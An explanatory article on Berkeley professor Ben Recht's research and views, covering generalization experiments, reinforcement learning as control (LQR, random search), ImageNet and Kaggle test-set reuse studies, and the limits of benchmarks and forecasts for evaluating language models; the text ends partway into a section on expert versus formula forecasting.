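# Ben Recht's skepticism of AGI narratives, AI forecasting and benchmark culture

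## Who is Ben Recht, and what did his work on learning and control show?

Benjamin Recht is a professor of electrical engineering and computer sciences at the University of California, Berkeley, who works on machine learning, optimization and control theory. He is also one of his field's better-known skeptics. He thinks machine learning works and that competition on shared tests has driven its progress, but he rejects much of the talk about artificial general intelligence (AGI, a disputed term, usually for AI that matches people at most intellectual work). He also rejects forecasts of when AGI will arrive and estimates of the probability that it will destroy humanity. He argues this on his blog, arg min, and in his book *The Irrational Decision*, published in March 2026.

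Recht earned his doctorate at the MIT Media Lab and taught at the University of Wisconsin–Madison before moving to Berkeley. He became known for three pieces of technical work. Random features, developed with Ali Rahimi, is a way to fit flexible models to large datasets with little computation. His work with Emmanuel Candès on matrix completion showed when one can recover a whole table of numbers, such as film ratings, from a small share of its entries. Hogwild!, written with colleagues at Wisconsin, lets many processors update the same model at once without waiting for each other. He also blogs about each lecture of his courses as he teaches them. In August, Recht (2026) wrote in *Fall Semester Announcements* that he had neither joined Anthropic nor taken leave, and that he would teach a graduate seminar on forecasting that fall.

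### Prediction from examples

Recht has described machine learning the same way for more than twenty years. In *Benchmarking Culture* (2026), he reuses a slide from 2003 that defines it as prediction from examples, and adds "that's it". Someone collects examples X (emails, say) and what they would like to know about each one, Y (spam or not), then writes a program that predicts Y from X with as few built-in assumptions as possible. Language models fit this definition because they predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text so far. Recht finds it annoying when people scold others for saying so. He writes that language models are next-token predictors and that this is fascinating, though he grants in a footnote that the products companies now sell contain much more than a language model.

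It is hard to know whether the program will work on new examples. Researchers fit it to a training set, then score it on a test set (or holdout set) kept out of training. A program that has only memorized its training examples will score perfectly on them and badly on the test set, which researchers call overfitting. A benchmark is a dataset and scoring method that many groups share so that they can rank rival methods. None of this proves that the next example will resemble the last. Recht cites David Hume on this point and concludes that machine learning has no foundation beyond evaluation.

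He has experimental grounds for that conclusion. Textbook theory held that models succeed on new examples because their capacity is limited. If a model is too simple to fit noise and yet fits the training data, it has probably found a real pattern. Zhang, Bengio, Hardt, Recht and Vinyals tested this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2017). They took CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes with 50,000 training images, and replaced every training label with a random one. Standard image networks still fitted the random labels perfectly, then scored at chance on the test set. They also fitted images of random pixels. Yet the same networks did well on new images when trained on the true labels.

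A network that can memorize any labeling has so much capacity that the usual theoretical guarantees are too weak to be useful, yet it generalizes. The standard fallback explanation was regularization, the techniques engineers add to discourage overfitting, but turning it off reduced accuracy only somewhat. Zhang and colleagues offered no replacement theory, so in practice researchers still had to rely on the test set to judge whether a network generalized.

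### The alchemy dispute

In December 2017, the largest machine learning conference, then called NIPS, gave Rahimi and Recht its "test of time" award for their 2007 paper on random features. Kernel methods, a leading tool when the paper appeared, compare every training example with every other, so the computation they need grows with at least the square of the number of examples. Rahimi and Recht instead passed each example through a set of randomly chosen functions and fitted only a linear model to the outputs. Rahimi, who then worked at Google, used the acceptance speech to complain about where the field had gone since. "Machine learning has become alchemy," he said, as quoted in Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* (2017). His complaint was that practitioners could not explain why their methods worked, or why they sometimes broke.

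Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who led AI research at Facebook at the time, called this insulting and, worse, wrong. He argued in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* that inventions usually come before theory, as the telescope preceded optics and the steam engine preceded thermodynamics. He also thought the attitude was dangerous. He said researchers had dropped neural networks for over ten years because the networks lacked guarantees, and had worked on provable methods instead. His list of those methods included "1957-style random feature methods", a jab at the paper that had won the award.

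In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi agreed that alchemical methods matter and said that math for its own sake would not help. He wanted simple experiments and simple theorems that a newcomer could learn from. He and Recht expanded on this in *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), clarifying that they had used "rigor" to mean, above all, better empiricism. They wanted controlled experiments like those physicists run, instead of trying things until a benchmark score goes up.

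That reply answers much of LeCun's complaint, since he had attacked a demand for theory that they say they were not making. But the history he cited is still an argument against holding back a working method until somebody understands it. One of the talk's examples was also flawed. Rahimi had described a network that failed after a small change in how software rounded numbers, to show how fragile training is. A colleague traced the failure to a setting that the change had rounded from 0.999 to 1, which caused divisions by zero. Rahimi and Recht acknowledge in the addendum that this was an ordinary bug. Two other examples of instability still stood.

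### A problem with a known answer

Within two months Recht had applied the same standard to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. This method had produced the era's most celebrated results, in Go and Atari games. In *Make It Happen* (2018), the first post of a long blog series, he wrote that audacious claims in press releases made him suspicious, especially when other researchers questioned whether anyone could reproduce them. The series, *An Outsider's Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018), contains a rule he named the linearization principle: if an algorithm does crazy things on linear models, it will do crazy things on complex nonlinear ones too. He then condensed the posts into a survey.

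*A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (Recht, 2018) treats its subject as a branch of control engineering. A system has a state $x_t$, such as the angles and speeds of a robot's joints. The controller chooses an action $u_t$, and the system moves to a new state $x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t, e_t)$, where $e_t$ is a random disturbance. A policy is a rule for choosing actions from what the controller has seen so far. Control engineers usually start from a well-specified $f$, but in reinforcement learning the learner does not know $f$.

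The simplest version of this that is still worth studying is the linear quadratic regulator, or LQR. The system moves by

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + e_t,$$

where the matrix $A$ describes how the state evolves by itself and $B$ how the action pushes it. Each step costs $x_t^T Q x_t + u_t^T R u_t$. The first term charges for being away from the target, which sits at zero, and the second charges for effort. If one knows $A$ and $B$, the best long-run policy is a fixed linear rule, $u_t = -K x_t$, with

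$$K = (R + B^T M B)^{-1} B^T M A,$$

and $M$ comes from solving the Riccati equation, $M = Q + A^T M A - A^T M B (R + B^T M B)^{-1} B^T M A$. Standard linear algebra does this quickly. The quantity $x^T M x$ measures how much future cost a starting state $x$ brings with it.

So for LQR, anyone can compute the best achievable performance, hide $A$ and $B$ from a learning algorithm, and measure exactly how far short it falls. Nobody can do that for a simulated humanoid, because the best possible score is unknown. New instances of LQR are also easy to generate, which makes it harder to tune a method to one favorable case.

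When $A$ and $B$ are hidden, there are two obvious approaches. The first, which engineers call nominal control, is to feed the system random actions, record what happens, use least squares to find the $A$ and $B$ that best predict each next state, and put those estimates into the Riccati equation. The second is direct policy search, which repeatedly runs a policy and adjusts it based on the reward, without ever estimating $A$ or $B$. In the popular version, policy gradient, the policy picks its actions partly at random, and the algorithm makes the actions that preceded high reward more likely.

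Policy search throws information away. With a state of $d$ numbers, every time step hands the model-fitter $d$ equations, while the policy searcher has only the reward to go on. Policy gradient is also touchy about things that should not matter. Take rewards between 0 and 1 and subtract a million from each: the ranking of policies is unchanged, but Recht calculates that the basic algorithm will now run a million times longer. (Practitioners subtract an average reward to avoid this, and in his own tests he could not get policy gradient to converge without such additions.)

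In his first test, the controller had to push a unit mass to a target position. With one run of ten time steps, the model-fitting method produced estimates correct to three digits and a nearly optimal controller. Policy gradient needed thousands of times as many samples. Least squares policy iteration, a third method that estimates the long-run value of each action, also succeeded with ten observations.

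The second test was harder. It used a simplified model of data-center cooling, with three machines that heat themselves and their neighbors. Without cooling, each machine's temperature is multiplied by 1.01 at every step, so the machines slowly overheat. If the fitted model estimates 0.99 instead of 1.01, it predicts that the machine cools by itself, and the resulting controller will under-cool it. Nominal control often produced controllers that failed to stabilize the system. The methods without a model did far worse, even with ten times the data, and policy iteration now performed worse than plain random search.

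One can object that the comparison is unfair because the model-fitter knows in advance, correctly, that the system is linear. Many researchers also hold that a good policy is often easier to find than a good model of a messy world. Recht's defense is the linearization principle, the idea that a complicated method has a flaw if it fails on a simple problem. That seems right, and it establishes that policy search is wasteful where a decent model is available, but it doesn't establish how often such a model is available.

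### Random search against the walking robots

The obvious next question was whether the famous benchmarks were as hard as people thought. Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, looked for the simplest model-free method that could solve them. Their policy is a single matrix $M$ (unrelated to the one in the Riccati equation) that multiplies the robot's state to give its action. There is no neural network. The algorithm goes as follows:

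1. Start with $M$ at zero.
2. Draw $N$ random matrices $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_N$ of the same shape as $M$.
3. For each one, run the robot twice, once with $M + \nu\delta_k$ and once with $M - \nu\delta_k$, where $\nu$ is a small number, and record the two total rewards $r_k^+$ and $r_k^-$.
4. Keep the $b$ directions whose better run scored highest.
5. Move $M$ by $\frac{\alpha}{b\,\sigma_R}\sum_k (r_k^+ - r_k^-)\,\delta_k$, where $\alpha$ is a step size and $\sigma_R$ is the spread of the rewards just collected.
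6. Update a running mean and spread of the states, use them to put all state variables on the same scale, and return to step 2.

Steps 2, 3 and the core of step 5 are at least fifty years old. The rest is three small additions: dividing by the spread, rescaling the states and dropping the weak directions.

The tasks were the six standard locomotion problems in the MuJoCo physics simulator, in which a simulated body earns reward for moving forward. The table gives the average number of episodes each method needed to reach a target reward, over three runs. Natural gradient and trust region policy optimization (TRPO) are refinements of policy gradient. Where Mania and colleagues list several versions of a method, the table shows the best one.

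| Task | Target reward | Random search | Natural gradient | TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 325 | 100 | 1,450 | never reached |
| Hopper | 3,120 | 1,973 | 8,640 | 10,000 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,430 | 1,707 | 6,000 | 4,250 |
| Walker2d | 4,390 | 24,000 | 25,680 | 14,250 |
| Ant | 3,580 | 20,800 | 30,000 | 73,500 |
| Humanoid | 6,000 | 142,600 | about 130,000 | unknown |

Random search did worse in other comparisons. On HalfCheetah, after ten million simulator steps, it scored 5,024, while soft actor-critic, a newer neural-network method, scored about 11,500. On Walker2d, after one million steps, it scored 894 against roughly 3,500 for proximal policy optimization (PPO), though with five million steps it passed soft actor-critic. The abstract's claim to match the state of the art is a little generous. The title's word, "competitive", is fair, and it was embarrassing that a linear rule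 found by random guessing did that well.

It also took little computation. Training the humanoid to a reward of 6,000 took a median of 21 minutes on one machine with 48 processors, or 16 hours of processor time. Evolution Strategies, a more elaborate random search from OpenAI, took 10 minutes on 1,440 processors, or 240 hours.

Because each run needed so little computing, the team could repeat each task with 100 random seeds, the numbers that fix the chance events in a run, which few others had done. The method succeeded about 70% of the time on five of the tasks and 20% of the time on Walker2d. Some humanoids hopped on one leg, walked backwards or swirled. Papers in the field commonly reported fewer than ten seeds, and with only three, every run could easily happen to succeed.

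The reward had problems. The humanoid earned 5 points for every time step it stayed upright, so one that stood still for 1,000 steps collected nearly 5,000. Earlier papers had set the threshold for success at 2,500 and at 5,280. Random search kept finding the policy of standing still, so Mania and colleagues had to remove the bonus during training, though they restored it for scoring. The results in the table therefore involved some human help.

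Mania and colleagues also acknowledged that researchers try many settings and then report how few episodes the best one needed, without counting the episodes used to find it. They had done this themselves when they added the rule that drops weak directions, which cut the episodes needed for Walker2d from 89,600 to 24,000. They argued that a simulated task is one instance of a problem, and that a method tuned to it may have been fitted to the simulator's quirks.

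Random search was still not Recht's recommended method. On the data-center problem, nominal control needed orders of magnitude less data than random search did. *Exploration in Action Space* (2020), a follow-up on the comparison, gives a reason random search did well on the robots. In one case, randomizing every action over a whole episode means searching 6,000 dimensions, while randomizing the policy's parameters means searching 17. Random search has this advantage only when the policy has few parameters.

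### What the safety guarantee covers

Nominal control's failures on the cooling problem matter more than its efficiency, because an unstable controller can wreck the equipment. Recht and his collaborators responded with a method they called Coarse-ID control. They fit a rough model from data, used statistics to bound its error, and designed a controller to perform acceptably for every system within that bound.

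For LQR they proved how good the result is. Let $J_\star$ be the lowest possible cost, $\hat{J}$ the cost of the learned controller, $d$ and $p$ the number of state and action variables, and $T$ the length of the observed record. Then

$$\hat{J} \le J_\star \left(1 + C\sqrt{(d+p)/T}\right).$$

Four times the data roughly halves the excess cost, and a finite amount of data is enough for the controller to keep the system stable. The factor $C$ stands for logarithmic terms and constants that depend on the system. In the cooling test, these robust controllers stabilized the system where nominal ones often had not. Their cost was only slightly higher when the model's error was estimated from data than when it was known exactly.

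The assumptions are strong. The system must be linear and unchanging over time, the controller must see the full state, and the true system must lie within the estimated bound, which is guaranteed only with high probability. A car that steers by camera through traffic violates several of these assumptions. Recht lists learning from raw sensors, learning during a single uninterrupted run, and coping with people as unsolved problems. He also concedes that nominal control seems to work well in industry, and that finding assumptions that explain this is an open problem.

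### From robots to language models

Most of the advice Recht drew from this work is about how to do research. He advised researchers to try a simple baseline before an elaborate method, to distrust results that rest on a handful of good runs, and to say what model they are using. "Model-free" almost always means only that a method has no model of how the state changes, and it still makes many other assumptions. With Mania and Guy, he also urged more work on model-based methods and on solutions to specific problems instead of general-purpose algorithms.

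The complaint about evaluation has held up well. In *RL is bottlenecked by evaluation, not algorithms*, Vinitsky (2026) observes that researchers still rely on tweaked variants of PPO after a decade of supposed improvements. He attributes this to the field having countless benchmarks but no agreed way to rank algorithms from their results. He argues that people care about Atari scores only because of an unstated promise that the gains will transfer to some other problem.

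Recht's preference for tailored solutions looks harder to defend. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder expects robotics to follow the same path as language models, with large-scale imitation of examples first and reinforcement learning in simulation afterwards. This is a prediction and a research program, so it doesn't yet refute Recht's view. A simulator is also a model of the dynamics, so some of Recht's position still holds.

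Reinforcement learning has since become central to language models, which Recht's 2018 survey did not discuss. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credits the jump in language models' performance since late 2024 to reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. Developers train these models with large amounts of reinforcement learning on questions whose answers a program can check. In 2016, LeCun said that if intelligence were a cake, reinforcement learning would be the cherry on top. *Lecture 5*, from the course that goes with Lambert's book, repeats the comparison but allows that reinforcement learning for agents may use more computing than the cherry suggests.

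Recht took this up with the statistician Damek Davis in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, October 2025). They reduce the popular algorithms to one recipe: sample questions, let the model generate several answers to each, mark the answers right or wrong, and adjust the model according to the marks. They then work out what each algorithm maximizes in terms of $p$, the probability that the model answers a given question correctly. REINFORCE, the oldest policy gradient algorithm, maximizes the average of $p$ over the questions. Rejection sampling, which trains only on the correct answers, maximizes something close to the average of $\log p$. GRPO, a widely used algorithm that divides each reward by the spread of rewards for that question, maximizes something close to the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$.

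All of these curves rise whenever $p$ rises, so on a single question, improving one improves the others. Across many questions, they weight gains differently because their slopes differ. When the model gets a question right one time in a hundred, a small gain in $p$ counts about 10 times as much under GRPO as under REINFORCE, and 100 times as much under the logarithm. When it gets the question right half the time, both factors are 2. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of the curves to plain $p$. They compare the argument over GRPO and REINFORCE to old arguments over which error formula is best for classification, where the best choice depends on the task.

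They also argue that the model must already get some answers right. If neither it nor the engineer can produce a correct answer, there is nothing to reinforce, and a better algorithm can't change that. With a success rate of one in a million and 16 samples per question, only about one batch in 60,000 would contain anything to learn from. But this limit applies to a model at a given moment. Because the same parameters serve every question, training on problems the model can sometimes solve may raise its success rate on harder ones enough for it to start learning from those too.

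## What did his ImageNet experiments find, and can benchmarks judge language models?

If Recht is right that machine learning has no foundation beyond evaluation, the field depends heavily on its test sets, and researchers do not treat them carefully. Textbooks tell researchers to keep the test set hidden and use it once, but they post popular test sets on the internet and score tens of thousands of models on them, adjusting each new model in light of earlier scores. The risk is adaptive overfitting, where scores rise because researchers keep fitting their choices to one set of examples, while the models get no better at anything else.

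### How far a reused test set can mislead

Suppose a researcher fixes $k$ models in advance and scores them on $n$ randomly drawn test images. For a single model, Hoeffding's inequality (a standard result about averages) limits the chance that the measured accuracy misses the true one by more than $\epsilon$ to $2e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$. The chance that at least one of the $k$ models misses by that much is at most $k$ times larger. Setting it to 5% and solving for $\epsilon$ gives

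$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/0.05)}{2n}}.$$

For 1,000 models and 10,000 images, $\epsilon$ is 0.023, so with 95% confidence every measured accuracy is within about 2.3 points of the true one. A million models would raise the margin only to 3.0 points, because $\epsilon$ depends on $k$ only through its logarithm.

This stops working once earlier scores influence which models come next. Suppose someone tests 1,000 classifiers that guess at random on 10,000 yes-or-no examples, keeps those that got more than half right, and combines their answers by majority vote. The combined classifier's true accuracy is still 50%, but it will score about 57% on the test set. Each classifier that was kept did slightly better on those examples by chance, and voting adds up these small advantages.

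The bound holds again if we count every model the researcher might have submitted. A test set of $n$ images allows $n+1$ different scores, and each score could lead to a different next model, so $k$ rounds allow up to $(n+1)^k$ models. With that number in place of $k$, the margin for 1,000 rounds grows from 2.3 points to 68, which is too wide to be useful. But researchers don't build classifiers by combining the votes of random guessers, so we can't tell from theory alone how close ordinary research comes to the worst case.

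### Rebuilding ImageNet

To find out, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for two heavily used benchmarks and rescored a decade's worth of models on them. One was CIFAR-10. The other was ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of photographs and whose yearly competition brought neural networks to prominence in 2012. (A footnote explains that the authors appear in alphabetical order and that "Ben did none of the work.")

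For CIFAR-10, the team drew 2,000 images from the larger collection that the original had come from, and two graduate students on the team labeled them, as students had done for the original. For ImageNet, the team collected photos uploaded to Flickr in about the same period as the originals and hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each worker saw a grid of 48 images and picked the ones that showed a given class, such as goldfish. An image's selection frequency is the share of workers who picked it. The team included original ImageNet images in the grids to measure their selection frequencies, then chose ten new images per class, 10,000 in all, that matched the distribution of the originals' frequencies.

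Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the loss amounted to about five years of progress. The ranking hardly moved, as this selection shows:

| Benchmark | Model | Old accuracy (%) | New accuracy (%) | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AutoAugment PyramidNet | 98.4 | 95.5 | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5 | 85.2 | 23 | 24 |
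| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6 | 73.1 | 31 | 31 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 64 | 64 |

The models' accuracies on the old and new test sets fall close to a straight line, with a slope of 1.69 for CIFAR-10 and 1.11 for ImageNet, so each point gained on the old test set brought more than a point on the new one. This is the main evidence against adaptive overfitting. Later models tended to lose less accuracy on the new images than earlier models did. If tuning on the old test set had inflated scores, later models should have lost the most, because they came out of more rounds of tuning.

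What else could lower every score and keep the order? Recht and colleagues sketch a simple possibility. Give each model a skill $s$ and each image a difficulty $\tau$, and let the model get the image right with probability $\Phi(s-\tau)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve. If difficulties are normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the model's accuracy is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right).$$

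Raising $\mu$ lowers every model's accuracy without changing the ranking. Models already near 100% lose fewer points, so harder images can produce a slope above 1 by themselves. This effect could mask a small amount of adaptive overfitting. The paper also acknowledges that its test would miss a penalty that was the same for every model.

Two more test sets from the same Flickr pool gave direct evidence that the images were harder. When the team used only images that at least 70% of workers had selected, average accuracy fell by 3.2 points instead of 11.8. When it used the ten most-selected images in each class, accuracy rose by 2.1 points. The team had checked all three sets by hand and removed wrong labels. So the selection rule, a detail of data cleaning, moved average accuracy by 14 points, about as much as the whole range among the convolutional networks tested, excluding AlexNet and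 its near equivalents. In a small trial on CIFAR-10, people did about as well on the images hardest for models as on the original ones.

### The matching error

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a flaw in how the new ImageNet images had been matched to the old. With only ten or so workers per image, a selection frequency is a noisy estimate. ImageNet's creators had already removed most unclear images, but the raw Flickr pool was full of them. So when a Flickr image and an ImageNet image both score 75%, the Flickr image is more likely to be an unclear one that scored high by chance. The paper compares this to flipping a pile of fair coins ten times each. A few will land heads every time, and only more flips can distinguish them from two-headed coins.

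Engstrom's team did the equivalent, showing each image to 40 new workers. In the original measurements, the new images had looked slightly clearer than the old ones, with average selection frequencies of 73% and 71%. In the team's measurements, the new images were less clear, at 80.7% against 85.2%. After correcting for the noise, the team could explain most of the 11.7-point (±1.0) drop in accuracy, leaving 3.6 points (±1.5) unexplained.

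This serious correction weakens the 2019 paper's more alarming conclusion, that classifiers lose eleven points even on a careful repeat of the same procedure. The repeat had accidentally made the test harder. But the conclusion about adaptive overfitting still holds, and may even be stronger, because harder images now explain more of the drop and less of it could come from reusing the test set.

### Test-set reuse at scale

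Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions, offers a cleaner test. It usually splits each test set at random into a public part and a private part. Entrants can tune their models against the public score during the competition, but they don't see the private score until the end. Since both parts come from the same source, harder images can't explain a gap between the two scores.

Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared the two scores across 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. Recht was again a co-author. They found little or no adaptive overfitting. The busiest of the 34 competitions scored on plain accuracy drew 35,247 submissions, and its public and private scores still agreed closely. Five of the 34 had noticeably larger gaps, but these had tiny test sets or a faulty split. (One had a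 public test set of 90 examples.)

The result is slightly less clear in the top tenth of entries, where some popular competitions showed gaps of around one point, and a stricter statistical test found more discrepancies than an idealized model of pure chance predicts. Roelofs and colleagues don't rule out mild overfitting, and they suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum for a test set. The study covers only classification, but most of the gains that thousands of people made over months of trying to climb these leaderboards were real.

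Part of the reason may be that models resemble each other. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared every pair among 66 ImageNet models and found that both were right or both were wrong on 85% of images on average, where independent mistakes would have given 62%. If two models make nearly the same mistakes, images that happen to be easy for one are easy for the other too, so scoring the second adds little risk of a fluke. This similarity makes it possible to score about four times as many models with the same guarantee. That figure applies to models fixed in advance, so similarity can't be the full explanation, and the paper presents it as one of several. Another is that researchers mostly care whether they have beaten the previous record, so only a little information leaks from the test set into the next model.

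These findings led Recht to reject the textbook warning against scoring a holdout set too many times, which he has listed on his blog among maxims he calls terrible advice. In *Overfitting to theories of overfitting*, Recht (2025) criticizes another of them, the bias-variance tradeoff. Textbooks split a model's expected error into bias (patterns it is too simple to fit) and variance (sensitivity to which data it happened to see), and teach that reducing one increases the other. Recht accepts the split but points out that the mathematics doesn't require one to rise when the other falls.

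### What a good score does not predict

The same experiments made him more pessimistic about how models perform outside the benchmark. In these studies, distribution shift hurt performance far more than reuse of the test set did. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was built on and the data it is later used on. Recht's medical examples are radiology models that fail when the X-ray machine changes and sepsis models that fail at a different hospital. He doubts that anyone can do much about this except keep updating the models.

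The ImageNet team also tested one example of a popular defense, a CIFAR-10 model trained to resist adversarial examples, which are images with tiny alterations designed to fool a classifier. The model fell almost exactly on the same line as the others, so the training gave no extra protection against ordinary variation in photographs. *Validity Challenges in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Miller, 2022), a Berkeley thesis that Recht co-supervised, went beyond images and rebuilt test sets for SQuAD, a benchmark of questions about written passages.

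Claims that machines had beaten people at ImageNet were also fragile. In 2015, researchers announced that a model had surpassed human performance, which they took to be a 5.1% error rate. That number came from one person who had trained on 500 images and then labeled 1,500. A second person, with less practice, got 12% wrong. In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Recht and several collaborators measured human labelers more carefully and found that only models from 2020 matched the best of them. On the 590 object classes, the best labeler had an error rate below 1% and still beat every model. Much of the human disadvantage came from telling apart ImageNet's 118 dog breeds, and the team had to consult the American Kennel Club on hard cases.

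### Competition as a scientific method

Recht still thinks benchmarks are how the field makes progress, and the history supports him. In 1959 Bill Highleyman and Louis Kamentsky of Bell Labs built a scanner and collected 1,800 handwritten characters, the 26 capital letters and ten digits from each of 50 people. Highleyman reported that he could not reproduce the results of Woody Bledsoe's rival method. Bledsoe asked for the data, and Highleyman mailed him the punch cards. Bledsoe trained on 40 of the writers and tested on the other 10, possibly the first time anyone had split data that way, and got about 60% of the characters wrong.

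C. K. Chow, at another company, used the same split and reduced the error to 41.7%. A team at the Stanford Research Institute later reached 31.7%, compared with about 15.7% for people. Bledsoe and the Stanford group both concluded that they needed much more data. Perhaps fewer than twenty copies of the dataset circulated, and Highleyman had left the subject by 1963. But his cards had already let strangers work on the same problem, compare their results, and identify a shared obstacle.

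The approach returned in the 1980s, when the US defense research agency DARPA began to judge its speech recognition projects by their scores on shared datasets. Researchers who had objected to two tests a year were soon testing themselves every hour. By the mid-1990s people were already complaining that shared datasets encouraged dull papers with tiny improvements.

In *Benchmarking Culture*, the March 2026 write-up of his talk at a conference on AI and culture, Recht credits the ImageNet competition with the switch to neural networks. He adds that the field declared protein folding solved because Google DeepMind's AlphaFold did so well in a competition, and that its success led to a Nobel Prize. He also cites "frictionless reproducibility", the statistician David Donoho's term for research in which data, code and a common scoring task are shared, so that anyone can rerun a result and try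 to beat it without relying on the researcher's argument.

Recht concludes from this that papers claiming something can't be predicted are invalid. A successful machine learning paper demonstrates that some method predicts Y from X. Critics like to write the opposite paper, that Y is *not* predictable from X, but he thinks nobody can establish that claim. He expects that someone, perhaps a high school student, will eventually change the rules slightly and make the prediction work.

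He is right that failure with one method proves little. But when many teams fail in an open competition, that is better evidence than one failed paper. In the Fragile Families Challenge, which ended in 2017, hundreds of researchers tried to predict outcomes for children at age 15, including their school grades and whether their family had been evicted. They had nearly 13,000 variables on more than 4,000 families, covering birth to age nine. Even the winning model did hardly better than a simple baseline. Someone may improve on that result, but anyone planning to base decisions on such predictions should take it seriously.

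### Why chatbots and agents are different

Recht's doubts about evaluating language models start from a definition of evaluation that he and Deb Raji adapted for a course they taught in 2025. The original came from Peter Rossi, who worked on evaluating social programs. They define evaluation as "measuring the difference between articulated expectations of a system and its actual performance," so someone has to state what they expect of a system before anyone can evaluate it.

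According to Recht, large institutions predictably evaluate by averages. The evaluation has to use numbers to be fair and legible to everyone involved, and it has to average them to cover many situations. Once people have agreed on an average to report, they start optimizing it, and machine learning is almost by definition the best tool for that. Recht uses the term "metrical determinism" for a related idea, that the choice of metric largely settles which method will win. Optimizing an average worked well for ImageNet because researchers agreed on the task and on what counted as a right answer.

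He thinks general-purpose models broke the arrangement, and he uses OpenAI's GPT series to show how. OpenAI described GPT-2 as a general-purpose predictor but still tested it in fairly standard ways. GPT-3's evaluations were harder to define, though OpenAI still reported tables of scores. OpenAI released GPT-4 with what Recht calls a press release formatted like a paper, in which it boasted of the model's results on standardized tests. He grants that the model exceeded people's expectations. But by then the research artifact was also a consumer product, and users were judging it by whatever they wanted from it.

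Recht says people judge coding agents, which write and run software with some independence, by programmers' experiences and "managers' fever dreams". Some nonprofits claim to measure agents objectively, but he dismisses them, partly by saying that the same "dirty money" funds them and the AI companies. That objection is about motives and doesn't show that their measurements are wrong. He concludes that "the future of generative AI will be evaluated with our wallets", and that no leaderboard will help.

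Moritz Hardt, who has worked with Recht on several of these studies, agrees that something has broken but is more optimistic about fixing it. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, he argues that the lasting product of a benchmark was always its ranking of models, because rankings carry over from one dataset to another while scores don't, even when the datasets are similar. Researchers built a dataset called ImageNot from noisy web images, making it as different from ImageNet as they could except in size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era model designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as they had on ImageNet.

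Hardt thinks language models threaten this stability in three ways. First, nobody outside the companies knows what a model saw in training, so a worse model may score higher because it had more training on material relevant to the test. He proposes training every model on the same task-specific material before comparing them, so that all are equally prepared.

Combining many tasks into one ranking causes a different problem, which economists know from voting. Suppose model A beats model B on two tasks out of three, and the leaderboard adds up their ranks, with the lowest total winning. A leads with 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 to B's 2 + 2 + 1 = 5. Now add two weak models that come last on the first two tasks but finish between B and A on the third. A's total rises to 6 and B's stays at 5, so B takes the lead, although neither model has changed. Hardt reports that adding weak models can also reorder the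 leaders on popular multi-task benchmarks, and that rankings are more sensitive to such irrelevant changes when the tasks are more diverse.

The hardest problem is how to grade models that outperform their human graders. Models used as judges are biased in their own favor. Statisticians can correct for this bias with a few human labels, but when the model being graded is at least as good as the judge, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of human labels would.

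So Hardt's work supports Recht's suspicion of a single overall score for a chatbot. It doesn't support giving up on leaderboards, and the case for measuring agents is better than Recht allows. A computer can check the results of many jobs given to agents, such as whether a repaired program passes its tests. Evaluators can write new tasks, keep them private and run every agent on them under the same conditions. Recht's paper with Davis relies on pass-or-fail marks of this kind when it analyzes how models learn from right and wrong answers. Such tasks have an articulated expectation, and an agent's success rate legitimately measures whether the agent meets it.

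His experiments suggest that an agent that beats another on private coding tasks is probably the better choice for similar work. But a benchmark success rate of 80% doesn't mean 80% at a particular company, whose code may be messier and whose staff may care about things the tests leave out. Even the ranking needs more caution than it did with ImageNet, because the ImageNet models learned from largely the same data and made many of the same mistakes. Sales aren't obviously a better measure, since people also buy software because it is cheap or because a manager believed the advertising.

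## Why does he distrust AI forecasts and p(doom) numbers?

Recht spent the fall of 2026 asking why people trust forecasts when, unlike with benchmark questions, nobody has the answers yet. His Berkeley graduate seminar, "Forecasting: A Critical Retrospective", covered weather, earthquakes, economics and elections, and reached prediction markets and the end of civilization in November. In *Beyond the Forecast* (2026), his retrospective on the course, he names metrical determinism as a central theme, because in forecasting, as in benchmarking, the scoring method largely determines the winner.

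### Why formulas beat experts

Recht's main example is an old dispute in psychology, which he revisits in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (2025). In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl compared how well experts and simple statistical formulas predicted people's behavior, such as whether a prisoner would reoffend on parole. The formulas were seldom worse and often much better. In the earliest study Meehl found, from the 1920s, the sociologist Ernest Burgess gave Illinois prisoners one point for each of 21 favorable factors, such as having held a job. One of the 68 men with at least 16 points committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

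A 2000 review of 136 such comparisons supported this. The formula was ahead by at least about five percentage points in 46% of them, roughly level with the expert in 48%, and clearly behind in fewer than 6%.

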